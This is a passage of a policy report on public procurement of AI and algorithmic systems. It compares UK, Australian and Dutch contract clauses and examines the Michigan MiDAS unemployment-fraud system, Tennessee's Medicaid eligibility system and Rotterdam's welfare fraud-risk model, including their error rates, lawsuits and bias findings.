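Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Procuring Trust* (Markham, 2026), an article for the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a system that relies on existing laws for each sector and the government's *AI Playbook*, which guides officials through each stage of an AI project. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, is binding, but it governs buying in general. For most contracts above £5 million, for example, the buyer must set and publish at least three performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. The rule does not require any of these indicators to cover accuracy or bias.

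A British buyer must follow the Act's procedures and ordinary law on data protection and discrimination, but nearly everything specific to AI is advice. An official buying a fraud-scoring system could meet the legal duty to set performance indicators by choosing uptime, response time and user satisfaction.

Markham recommends five documents rather than a list of questions for bidders, which she thinks tends to produce little usable evidence. The first is a one-page brief in which the buyer states what the tool will influence and what error rate the buyer can accept. The others are a map of where data goes, a summary of test results, a plan for monitoring and updates, and a route for reviewing disputed outputs. The brief would fill in much of the EU's Annex G. She wants liability to depend on control, so that a buyer that fine-tunes a model on its own data carries more of the risk than one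 that buys a finished service.

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins argues that the EU clauses are useful in Britain too. A British buyer that adopts them gets the EU AI Act's duties only as contract terms, which it must enforce itself because no British regulator applies the Act.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal departments on buying technology, published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*, the new version covers more kinds of use than the first and follows Australian rules on privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The European drafters, by contrast, built their clauses around a statute that had not yet come into effect. The Australian clauses are meant to help purchasers and bind a supplier only once an agency includes them in a contract,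 though privacy and copyright laws apply to the supplier either way.

### Who uses the clauses

Nobody appears to have counted the European contracts that contain model clauses, as Kim and Kesari did for three American states. The best evidence comes from TenderNed, the Dutch government's tender website, where buyers have attached some version of the clauses to at least six tenders.

| Document in the tender | What the buyer did |
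|---|---|
| Municipal model provisions | Attached Amsterdam's kind of transparency duties and audit right |
| 's-Hertogenbosch, December 2022 | Issued the municipal provisions as its own final text |
| Amsterdam-led draft | Attached an unfinished version from the city's project on algorithms |
| Contract terms of 1 July 2025 | Used a later version, marked final |
| Kadaster, the land registry | Rewrote the provisions and added duties |
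| ProRail, the rail network manager | Adapted the EU high-risk clauses |

The second row refers to Gemeente ’s-Hertogenbosch's *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2022), and the third and fourth to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik* and *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025). A signed contract may differ from what the buyer asked for in the tender.

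The two larger organisations changed the text most. Kadaster's *Voorwaarden Artificial Intelligence (AI) en Algoritmische toepassingen (AT)* requires a supplier that starts using AI during the contract to report this in writing within five days. If Kadaster considers the AI undesirable, it can end the contract on 30 days' notice. American cities that could not switch off new AI features in their office software had no such option. The reporting duty would also apply to a consultancy that started using a chatbot to do its work, the kind of use that led Deloitte to refund part of its fee in Australia. The EU clauses do not cover such use, because they deal with the AI system that the supplier delivers.

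ProRail's *Aanvullende bepalingen voor de oplevering van een algoritmische toepassing* adds a definition of AI agents and a broad definition of an incident, which includes misclassifications, a significant fall in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. It also requires the supplier to back up its training data every three months. It has about three pages on transparency measures and two on human oversight, while the EU text has a single instruction for each. But a bidder could reasonably ask which terms applied, because several articles still carry the template's "optional" label, and one definition refers to a conformity assessment by ProRail although the annex lists that assessment among the supplier's duties.

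Clauses can also become part of standard purchasing conditions. The Gemeenteblad (2024), the official gazette for Dutch municipalities, contains general IT conditions that define an algorithmic application in nearly the same words as the Amsterdam provisions. PIANOo, the national procurement centre, published *Module bij de Modelovereenkomst ARBIT-2022 voor de levering van een AI-systeem* (2024), a high-risk module for the central government's standard IT contract. Such standard terms probably matter more than individual tenders, because an official who buys ordinary software under them gets the wording without having to think about AI.

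There appears to be no public record of a buyer using the audit right in these clauses. That is some evidence that buyers haven't used it, because both the municipal and EU versions let a buyer publish an audit's conclusions, and the municipal version gives that right priority over the vendor's confidentiality. But buyers may have carried out audits without publicising them, or settled faults after requesting documents. Cost may also deter buyers, who pay the auditor and usually a fee for the supplier's time. They avoid the supplier's fee only if the audit finds a failure.

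The wording of the clauses suggests that they have rarely been used. After an audit, the supplier must repair the defects if it has broken its obligations "under this article". Read literally, that covers only the audit article, so a supplier that cooperated fully with the audit could argue that it has no duty to repair a biased model. A separate article on corrective action covers such defects in the EU version, but the same phrase appears in the Dutch municipal text, and the drafters seem to have copied it from there. Lawyers would probably have noticed the problem the first time a buyer and a supplier fought over an audit.

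### Whether a buyer can act as a regulator

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol who has followed the EU clauses since their first edition, calls them an "empty regulatory shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He argues that because the annexes are blank, a buyer will refer to technical standards that industry helps to write, negotiate with a vendor that knows more, or ask the bidders to propose their own accuracy levels. He calls this "regulatory tunnelling" because the power to set the rules passes through the contract to somebody else.

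He thinks the few buyers with enough skill to fill in the annexes would have written similar terms anyway. For the rest, the clauses may be worse than nothing if officials believe that attaching them has dealt with the problem. The light version adds to this risk because its 2023 edition left out audits, corrective action and quality management unless the buyer added them, and he expected most AI purchases to use it.

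His second point is about independence. The department that decides whether a new system is good enough has also announced it and wants it to start on time. A failed audit would embarrass the officials who chose the vendor. In *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement*, Sanchez-Graells extends the argument to AI at borders and warns that both the EU and British approaches expose the public sector to capture by its suppliers. He wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and to certify the standards behind them.

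The drafters' own claims for the clauses are more modest than the claims he attacks. The Commission calls its text a working document and leaves full responsibility with the buyer. Prinsen and Naves presented theirs as a first step towards good practice and told buyers to judge whether each part suited the system. The association of Dutch municipalities, VNG (2022), told councils to invest in their own knowledge of algorithms and described applying the guidelines as a large and complex task. The last chapter of a buyers' guide from PIANOo (2025) warns that the job is not finished when the contract is signed. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the privacy lawyer Wall expects the clauses to become a reliable source of best practice for private contracts as well.

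Sanchez-Graells is right about the annexes, which the 2025 update left as empty as before. The standards that might have filled them are late. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Buyers have almost no official standards to cite, so they have to write their own terms or accept the vendor's.

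He seems to underrate what skilled buyers gain from model clauses. ProRail could presumably have written its own terms, yet it started from the EU text and spent its effort on incidents and agents. A template also saves weeks of argument over routine matters such as who owns the data. Some duties work without any number in an annex, so a small council can demand the technical file, publish a system's purpose and take back its data even if nobody on its staff can set an accuracy threshold.

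The drafters have no comparable answer to the buyer's lack of independence. Nothing in the clauses obliges a buyer to audit, publish a finding or tell the people affected, and a department can waive any of its rights without explaining why. Better training would help officials read a test report, but a bad report might still end their own project. An authority like the one Sanchez-Graells proposes would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need the same scarce specialists and could delay the many harmless purchases along with the dangerous ones. Limiting it to high-risk systems, which the AI Act already defines, would reduce the number of purchases it had to review.

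## Benefit systems built by contractors in Michigan and Tennessee

Courts have heard lawsuits in Michigan and Tennessee over contractors' software that decided benefit claims wrongly. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could accuse people of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it, often without any official reading the file. Deloitte assembled the system Tennessee uses to decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage.

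The Michigan and Tennessee systems mostly apply rules that people wrote, and neither state had bought a model that learns from data. Their contracts are still relevant to AI because an agency that buys a learned model must also agree with its contractor, often one of the same firms, on who defines fraud, who tests the results and who pays for mistakes.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

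The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, ran on software from Fast Enterprises. According to the plaintiffs' allegations, as summarized by the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), it searched records from employers, state agencies and the federal government for income that claimants had not reported. The most detailed account of what happened next is Judge David Lawson's December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

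When the records didn't match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had agreed to electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and those who received paper notices had 14. The program could not assess intent. If the claimant didn't answer, it recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant wrote that the mistake was innocent.

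MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a list of what the claimant owed. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system demanded payment and seized tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. Many people missed the deadline because the notices went to an old address or to an online account they had stopped using once their benefits ended.

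Much of the trouble came from income spreading, which divides a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Employers report wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other six. Her employer reports $9,100, which averages $700 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $700 in each week she was out of work. Her claim was truthful, and a caseworker could have confirmed that by asking the employer for her last day.

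Staff could carry out most of the steps themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software, called logic trees, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. It could also be hard to tell afterwards whether a person had been involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log had the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

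### How many findings were wrong

Accounts of MiDAS put the number of people it falsely accused at either 34,000 or 40,000, and its error rate at 93 percent. These figures come from different counts.

The 93 percent figure comes from a partial review and applies to cases that the computer had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases when the figure became public. The state finished the review in August 2017. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

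| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 43,928 |

The exact total comes from SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, and the other two numbers in the last column are calculated from rounded percentages. So the 34,000 figure matches the findings that the computer made alone and the state later reversed. The 40,000 figure also includes roughly 6,000 findings that the computer made alone and the state upheld.

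The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, an average of about 1.26 cases each. If the reversed cases had the same ratio of cases to people, the state wrongly accused about 35,000 people.

The state later withdrew 44 percent of the findings even where an investigator had handled the file. Those cases would have met a contract term requiring "human review."

According to the state, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had still received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives more weight to the software's role. In it, officials said that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72 percent of the cases they reversed. That figure covered only part of the review, and both accounts came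 from the agency reviewing its own decisions, so it remains uncertain how many of the reversed cases involved honest overpayments and how many involved no overpayment at all.

### What one finding could cost

The bill consisted mainly of the benefits the agency wanted back and a penalty of up to four times that amount. The agency recorded that Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in the federal suit, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014 and so had not been entitled to her $362 weekly benefit. The identical weekly amounts suggest income spreading.

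Benefits to repay: 13 × $362 = $4,706

Penalty: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824

Total: $23,530

The court's opinion gives a total of $24,530, which is $1,000 more than the sum of its own figures. With the penalty added to her debt, Cole filed for bankruptcy. A person back in work might have repaid the rest within a year or two. She later signed a judgment admitting fraud, so the finding against her has not been proven false, although someone in bankruptcy with that much debt might sign for reasons other than guilt.

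The agency later admitted that its finding against Grant Bauserman was false. He had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, and in December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He did everything the notices asked and protested online on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. It declared its finding "null and void" on 30 September, almost ten months after telling him he owed the money, and then returned his refund.

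The agency collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk through her wages and tax refunds over about two years. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal suit, had a $7,095 overpayment and a $28,380 penalty. After she filed for bankruptcy, the agency went to court in January 2017 to prevent the debt from being erased. It issued a new decision in her case the next month.

State law, not Fast or the agency, set the penalty at 400 percent, and the official in charge said she could not lower it on her own, the Associated Press reported. MiDAS made the law far harsher in practice than it had been when an official had to find that each person had lied.

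### The tender asked for decisions without staff

Michigan hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, to help write the tender, so the firm had influenced the system's design before Fast signed its contract on 29 August 2011. The tender asked bidders to supply the automated decision-making that later caused so much harm. According to the district court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the system had to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It also had to issue a decision automatically when a questionnaire went unanswered.

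CSG also reviewed how the agency dealt with fraud and recommended income spreading where an employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible record of earnings. It wanted the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because such a finding seemed too harsh on the claimant. It also suggested that questionnaires offer fewer answer options that led to a finding of no fraud.

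Some of CSG's advice would have protected people. It wanted the questionnaire to make clear that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. It also proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This contradicted the tender CSG had helped to write. The agency adopted the income spreading but left out the clearer wording.

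### What the contracts checked

CSG then ran the office that oversaw the project. Its contract promised "independent oversight" of schedule, scope, budget and the delivery of what the agency had requested. These duties did not include checking whether the people the system accused had committed fraud. The state was paying CSG to check that MiDAS matched a specification CSG had helped to write.

Fast also agreed to produce templates for letters and questionnaires that met state and federal requirements on delivery, and to keep the system working as the state expected after launch. It told the state that its product would comply with the law. Kim and Kesari report that the contract had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance. They give its price as $47 million in one passage and $52 million in another without explaining the difference. Their total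 of $125 million appears to be the lower price plus $78 million for the replacement system, which the state would eventually have had to buy anyway.

Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the error rate early. An independent audit could have done so. At the error rate the state later found, a reviewer who picked 20 of the computer's findings at random and called the employers would have expected about 17 to be wrong. Bias testing would have been less useful, because a system can be wrong equally often about every group.

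MiDAS would have passed ordinary acceptance testing because the software correctly applied its rule, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, testified that apart from a few hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do." A useful test has to compare the output with the facts of the case and with the law.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. Outsiders mainly saw the effects, such as the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state auditor general's audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). In August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off. The agency needed no contractual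 right to do this and could have done it at any time in the previous 22 months.

A month later the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system is not allowed to make a fraud determination. Moffett-Massey replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department held to its view and made it a formal finding that November. Michigan has since passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law binds the agency regardless of which firm supplies its software.

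### Who answered for the harm

The claimants sued almost everyone involved. To settle a first case against agency officials, the state suspended collection and agreed to review its findings. Claimants sought damages in two other cases.

| Defendant | Part in MiDAS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Set the rules and used the system | Paid $20 million to settle in 2022 |
| Two agency supervisors | Headed the agency and its policy unit | Immune from the federal claim, 2023 |
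| Fast Enterprises | Built and maintained the system | Claim still pending in June 2023 |
| CSG | Advised on the tender and managed the project | Claim still pending in June 2023 |

Bauserman sued the agency in state court in September 2015. Michigan argued that claimants already had a remedy in the appeals process and could not also seek damages under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can recover money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right, and the third would have applied an older test and denied damages under it. Bridge Michigan reported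 that the state paid $20 million that autumn to settle the class action. This was in addition to $20.8 million in refunds announced in 2017.

The contractors faced claims in the federal case *Cahoo*. A federal civil rights law lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to deprive them of a constitutional right, which can include a private firm that works closely with the state. Fast and CSG replied that they had built what the state specified, and there was good evidence for this. An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees and Fast only coded them. CSG's chief executive said his firm had no power to set policy, choose the rules or run the software.

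Judge Lawson refused to dismiss the claims. He accepted that the agency had the final say, but reasoned that several parties can cause the same injury and thought Fast had many reasons to question the agency's instructions. Fast also said it had acted in good faith because no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. The judge noted that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The appeals court had earlier observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" when it rejected an argument that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue.

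His reasoning about CSG matters more for consultancies. In 2020 he called CSG's position the closer call and suggested that a firm might not be answerable for advice alone when the client freely chooses to follow it, but CSG had also managed the project. By 2021 he was willing to count the advice too. He compared CSG with a probation officer who recommends a treatment programme to a judge. The judge makes the order, but it is no surprise when the judge follows the officer's advice, and the agency had hired CSG because it lacked the expertise to decide such questions itself.

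These rulings let the claims continue towards trial but did not find either firm liable. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2020), the same court declined to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, which left a handful of individuals facing two companies. Four plaintiffs remained when the Sixth Circuit decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* in June 2023. The court held that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune, because each of the four had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

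Six years after the suit began, no court had ordered a contractor to pay anything. The state could in principle have tried to recover part of its costs from Fast, which had promised a lawful product, but Fast could easily have answered that the state's officials had supplied the rules.

### Michigan's next system

In November 2022 Michigan awarded Deloitte a ten-year, $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency's director, Dale (2023), told the state's auditor general that the replacement would be an "open system" with easier access to the agency's own data and faster changes in a crisis. The agency also brought in Civilla, a Detroit nonprofit, to make the process less confusing for claimants.

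These changes reduce lock-in and improve the quality of forms, but they don't show that the software will be right about individual claimants. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits in the Deloitte contract, a gap they also criticise in the first purchase.

By then the agency had also made the opposite mistake, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Bridge Michigan reports that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Under an audit term that counted only false accusations, removing those controls would have looked like an improvement.

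### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Deloitte already had long experience of this kind of work. Tennessee hired it as the integrator of an eligibility system for TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, after Northrop Grumman's attempt failed. The system took over eligibility decisions statewide in 2019 and has cost more than $400 million.

Enrollees who had lost coverage filed a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, in 2020. Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for them in August 2024 after a trial. He found that the system had failed to load some people's data correctly, had placed people in the wrong households, and had ended coverage without properly considering every category under which a person might qualify. A disabled woman whose income rises above the limit in one category, for example, may still qualify in another, and federal law requires the state to check before it ends her coverage. Crenshaw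 wrote that keeping coverage should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering", and held that TennCare had violated the Medicaid statute, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

The Tennessee plaintiffs sued Stephen Smith, the director of TennCare, but not Deloitte, because federal law makes one state agency responsible for Medicaid, even when the state hires a contractor. The Michigan plaintiffs sued the contractors as well as the state, and by 2023 they had gained little from suing the contractors, while the Tennessee plaintiffs won a judgment by suing only the state. But a judgment against a state can only order the state to correct its system, and the state must then go back to the contractor that built it.

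### Who pays for a correction

If the contract treats a fault as a defect, the contractor normally repairs it at its own expense, but if the contract treats the correction as a change, it needs a change order and the state pays.

Suppose a state's specification lists ten eligibility categories for the software to check before it ends anyone's coverage, but the law recognises twelve. If the contractor built all ten, the product matches the specification, and adding the other two counts as a change. If the specification had required a check of "every category in federal and state law", the missing two would be a defect, though the people who lost their coverage would be in the same position.

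At 4,000 hours of work and $150 an hour, the change would cost $600,000. The federal government pays up to 90 percent of the cost of developing Medicaid eligibility systems, so the state might pay as little as $60,000. The state therefore has a weak incentive to spend months arguing that the fault is a defect, especially with an integrator whose staff it still needs.

KFF Health News, a nonprofit health policy newsroom, investigated these contracts in 2024. It found that 25 states had hired Deloitte for their eligibility systems, under contracts worth at least $6 billion, and that corrections could take years and cost states millions. Deloitte says the states own the systems and decide the policies and processes in them.

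That reply is partly persuasive, as it was for Fast. Medicaid rules differ between states, officials sign off the requirements, and a contractor that overrode them would be making law. The reply is less persuasive when the same fault appears in several states, because a firm with 25 clients can notice a pattern that no single client can. Advocacy groups including EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission in January 2024 to investigate Deloitte over errors in the Texas system. A state could require in the contract that the integrator report any fault it finds in a similar system elsewhere and repair it without a change order.

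### Work requirements and the next round of changes

States are now ordering some of the largest changes ever made to these systems. A federal law of July 2025 requires most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity, starting by 1 January 2027 unless their state obtains a delay. Congress gave the health department until 1 June 2026 to issue the detailed rules, a deadline that left states without a delay seven months to build software that follows them. KFF Health News reports that states are paying Deloitte, Accenture and other firms millions of dollars for the work. Tennessee had not expanded Medicaid when the law passed, so the requirement mainly affects other states.

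Georgia began a similar scheme in 2023 on a system that Deloitte runs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2025 that about $54 million had gone on administering the scheme and about $26 million on health care. Much of the administrative money went on changing the eligibility system. The ratio of administrative to health care spending should be lower in a state that adds the rule to an existing programme with many more enrollees, because the administrative costs would be spread more widely.

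The new rule also repeats Michigan's problem with quarterly wages. People can satisfy it by earning at least 80 times the minimum wage in a month, which is $580 at the federal rate. Suppose a woman earns $1,500 in January and nothing in February or March. She meets the requirement in January, but if the state has only her quarterly total and spreads it evenly, she appears to have earned $500 a month and fails in all three. If she had earned $1,800 in January, she would appear to pass in all three. People whose compliance can't be confirmed from the records get 30 days to prove it, which is longer than MiDAS allowed, but not responding again counts against them.

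AI could enter these systems through the same change orders. An integrator might offer to add a model to a contract that a state signed years earlier, such as one that reads uploaded payslips or predicts which enrollees are exempt because of illness. The state would not have to run a new tender, and the old contract would probably contain no test of the model's accuracy.

Such a model would also weaken the contractors' main defence, which is that the agency specified the rules. Geskey could object to the rule that silence meant fraud because it was written down, and Fast could show that the agency had supplied it. When a model rejects a blurred payslip, no official has specified the reason. The integrator or its supplier chose the model, the training data and probably the confidence level below which it rejects a document. A state that signs the change order without a term requiring testing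 would therefore be accepting responsibility for choices it never made.

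## Rotterdam's fraud-risk model and the consultancy that built it

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a machine-learning model to list welfare recipients for investigation. The city developed the model with the consultancy Accenture. After the firm's contract ended in 2018, the city ran and retrained the model itself. No official had written the model's rules, whereas officials in Michigan could read the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

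### How the score selected people

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. The model gave each of them a score between 0 and 1, based on 315 attributes in the city's files, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later tested it. Some attributes were facts such as age, sex, district and number of children, others counted a person's dealings with the city, and 54 recorded caseworkers' own judgements, including remarks on appearance. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, reports that the model converted any remark in the general comments field to a 1 and an empty field to a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

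The model was trained on the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. The software combined their results into one score. Because a woman and a man could face different questions after the first branch, nobody could say in general how much a single attribute affected the score.

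The city ranked everyone by score, and investigators called in about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. They also checked people chosen at random and people in a changing category, such as all men in one postcode. A high score did not reduce anyone's benefit by itself, but the check that followed could lead to a reduction. Some people only had to show bank statements, while others had a home visit. In one case, investigators went through a mother's laundry and counted the toothbrushes, and an official review later upheld her complaint.

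Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's report to the city, defines a past case as "unlawful" if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The team chose this definition because the files did not always show intent, so the model did not predict fraud in the ordinary sense. Someone who forgot to report a new flatmate had the same label as someone who hid a salary.

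### What Accenture delivered

The city's welfare and research departments commissioned the project in 2016 from Accenture and the Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences. One stated aim was to teach city staff the new techniques. Accenture also promised, in a 2017 presentation, that the approach would produce "unbiased citizen outcomes" and "a fair distribution of welfare".

Much of the technical work was careful. An early version of the model associated living in Suriname, or in the Dutch city of Breda, with receiving money unlawfully, because investigators had found out where these recipients really lived and corrected their files. The model was using the results of the investigations it was supposed to predict, so it would have been useless on anyone the city hadn't yet investigated. The team solved this by reconstructing each file as it stood just before the investigation.

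In spring 2017 the team tried the model on real cases. Investigators checked 151 people from the thousand highest scorers and 101 people chosen at random, without knowing who belonged to which group.

| Result of the check | High scorers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The team concluded that "the model works". The difference in ended benefits is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the last row is weaker evidence, since a useless model would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Cruder methods also did fairly well. When the city earlier checked men who lived in someone else's household, it ended 23.5 percent of their benefits.

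The team estimated that the model could save about €2 million a year if the city used it for 3,000 re-examinations. The city later made about 1,000 a year, which would save about €670,000 at the same rate.

The team had defined success as a higher share of hits among people with high risk scores. That definition did not cover whether the checks fell more heavily on some groups, although Accenture had promised unbiased outcomes.

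### What changed in 2018

In the summer of 2018 the team moved the code and data to a new server and wrote a manual for producing the list and retraining the model. The research department would supply a ranked list four times a year, and the welfare department would own the product and decide whom to exclude. The team told staff not to use the scores for further analysis or communication because they were hard to interpret, which left officials with little basis for explaining why a person ranked high.

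This handover probably explains why sources give different starting dates. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) date the model's use from 2018, while the journalists count from the 2017 pilot.

The city retrained the model every year and, by its own account, changed the selection of variables four times. About 30 percent of the variables in the 2020–21 version had not been in the 2017–18 version. Accenture later told WIRED that it had "delivered a startup model" and passed it to the city when its contract ended.

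Everyone in the high-scoring pilot group had appeared in the fraud records before, compared with 31 percent of the random group. An earlier appearance could mean only a tip-off, and most of the high-scoring group had an earlier check marked negative. The team warned the city that these people could find it hard to escape suspicion, and that the model could reinforce itself. If the city keeps checking the same people, it will find some of their errors, and the next version of the model will learn from those errors that such people are risky.

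Frequent contact with the city also raised the score. The team asked whether people with frequent contact broke the rules more often or were only more likely to be caught. It also noticed that high scorers left welfare for work or study more often than others, so the city risked investigating people who were about to leave welfare anyway. The team gave the enforcement unit some ideas for improving the model, and the unit was interested but did not adopt them at the time.

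### What the city's audit office found

Rotterdam has an audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, that is separate from the national one. On 15 April 2021 it published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report on the city's algorithms that uses the fraud model as its main example.

The auditors' best-known finding concerned proxies, attributes that stand in for something else. A recipient who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to have migrated to the Netherlands, so a model that uses literacy to score recipients can select people partly by origin, even without a field for origin. The auditors said this could bias the results and that the city had done too little to prevent it.

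Most of their other findings were about organisation. The city had no complete list of its algorithms, and nobody had overall responsibility for them. Developers and users did not coordinate enough. Nobody could trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the fraud model, and a recipient could not find out what part the model had played in an invitation. The city also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they did better than older methods. The 2017 pilot had made this comparison, but only for an early version of one model.

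The audit office made six recommendations on responsibility, transparency and fairness. The city's executive accepted all of them but did not immediately stop using the model. Four days after publication, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the council, asking it to halt the profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

The day after the report came out, two members of parliament had already asked the national government to intervene. *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021) records their questions and the 3 June reply from Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, who said that cities are responsible for their own compliance with the law. He also passed on Rotterdam's defence that its internal auditors, whom the city had asked to examine the model before the Rekenkamer did, had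 found that the developers had thought carefully about bias. The auditors noted that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. This was weak reassurance, because the model did use sex, which Dutch equal-treatment law protects.

Accounts differ on when the city stopped using the model. Lighthouse Reports says mid-2021 and WIRED says late 2021. The trade site Gemeente.nu says the city switched it off immediately, but Knops's answers imply it was still in use seven weeks after the audit. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove.

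### How the journalists got inside the model

The journalists had no statutory right to enter the city's offices or question its staff. They relied on freedom-of-information law and sent more than 100 requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of variables, performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It handed over the trained model in autumn 2022, after months of negotiation and the prospect of a court case. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent charts of each variable in a web file. The journalists found the real records in the file's code (Feathers 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). The records contained no names, phone numbers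 or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked the newsroom to delete the data. The newsroom kept the data for its analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

| Who looked | What they had | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The city's invitation to examine the model | Careful thought about bias, poor communication with the public |
| Rekenkamer Rotterdam | A legal right to the city's documents | Unclear responsibility and a risk of bias through literacy |
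| Lighthouse Reports and WIRED | Code, evaluations, the model file and, by accident, training records | The size of the differences between groups |

The Rekenkamer had the stronger legal position and could question officials about undocumented choices, but its summary reports only a chance of bias. The journalists could quantify the bias because they could run the model.

Neither the public nor the journalists saw the results of individual investigations, so only the city knows whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

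### The size of the differences

The journalists counted a score as high-risk if it was in the top 10 percent, the threshold the city used in its own tests. They scored the training records unchanged to see which groups the model flagged more often. To isolate the effect of one attribute, they also made two copies of all the records and changed only that attribute, so that everyone in one copy was a woman and everyone in the other was a man.

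| Comparison | Records as they stood | Only this attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | Not given as one figure | 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk |
| Language requirement not passed, against passed | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |
| Women against men | Average score 0.01 higher | 1.25 times |
| Parents against non-parents | Just over 2 times | Slight increase |

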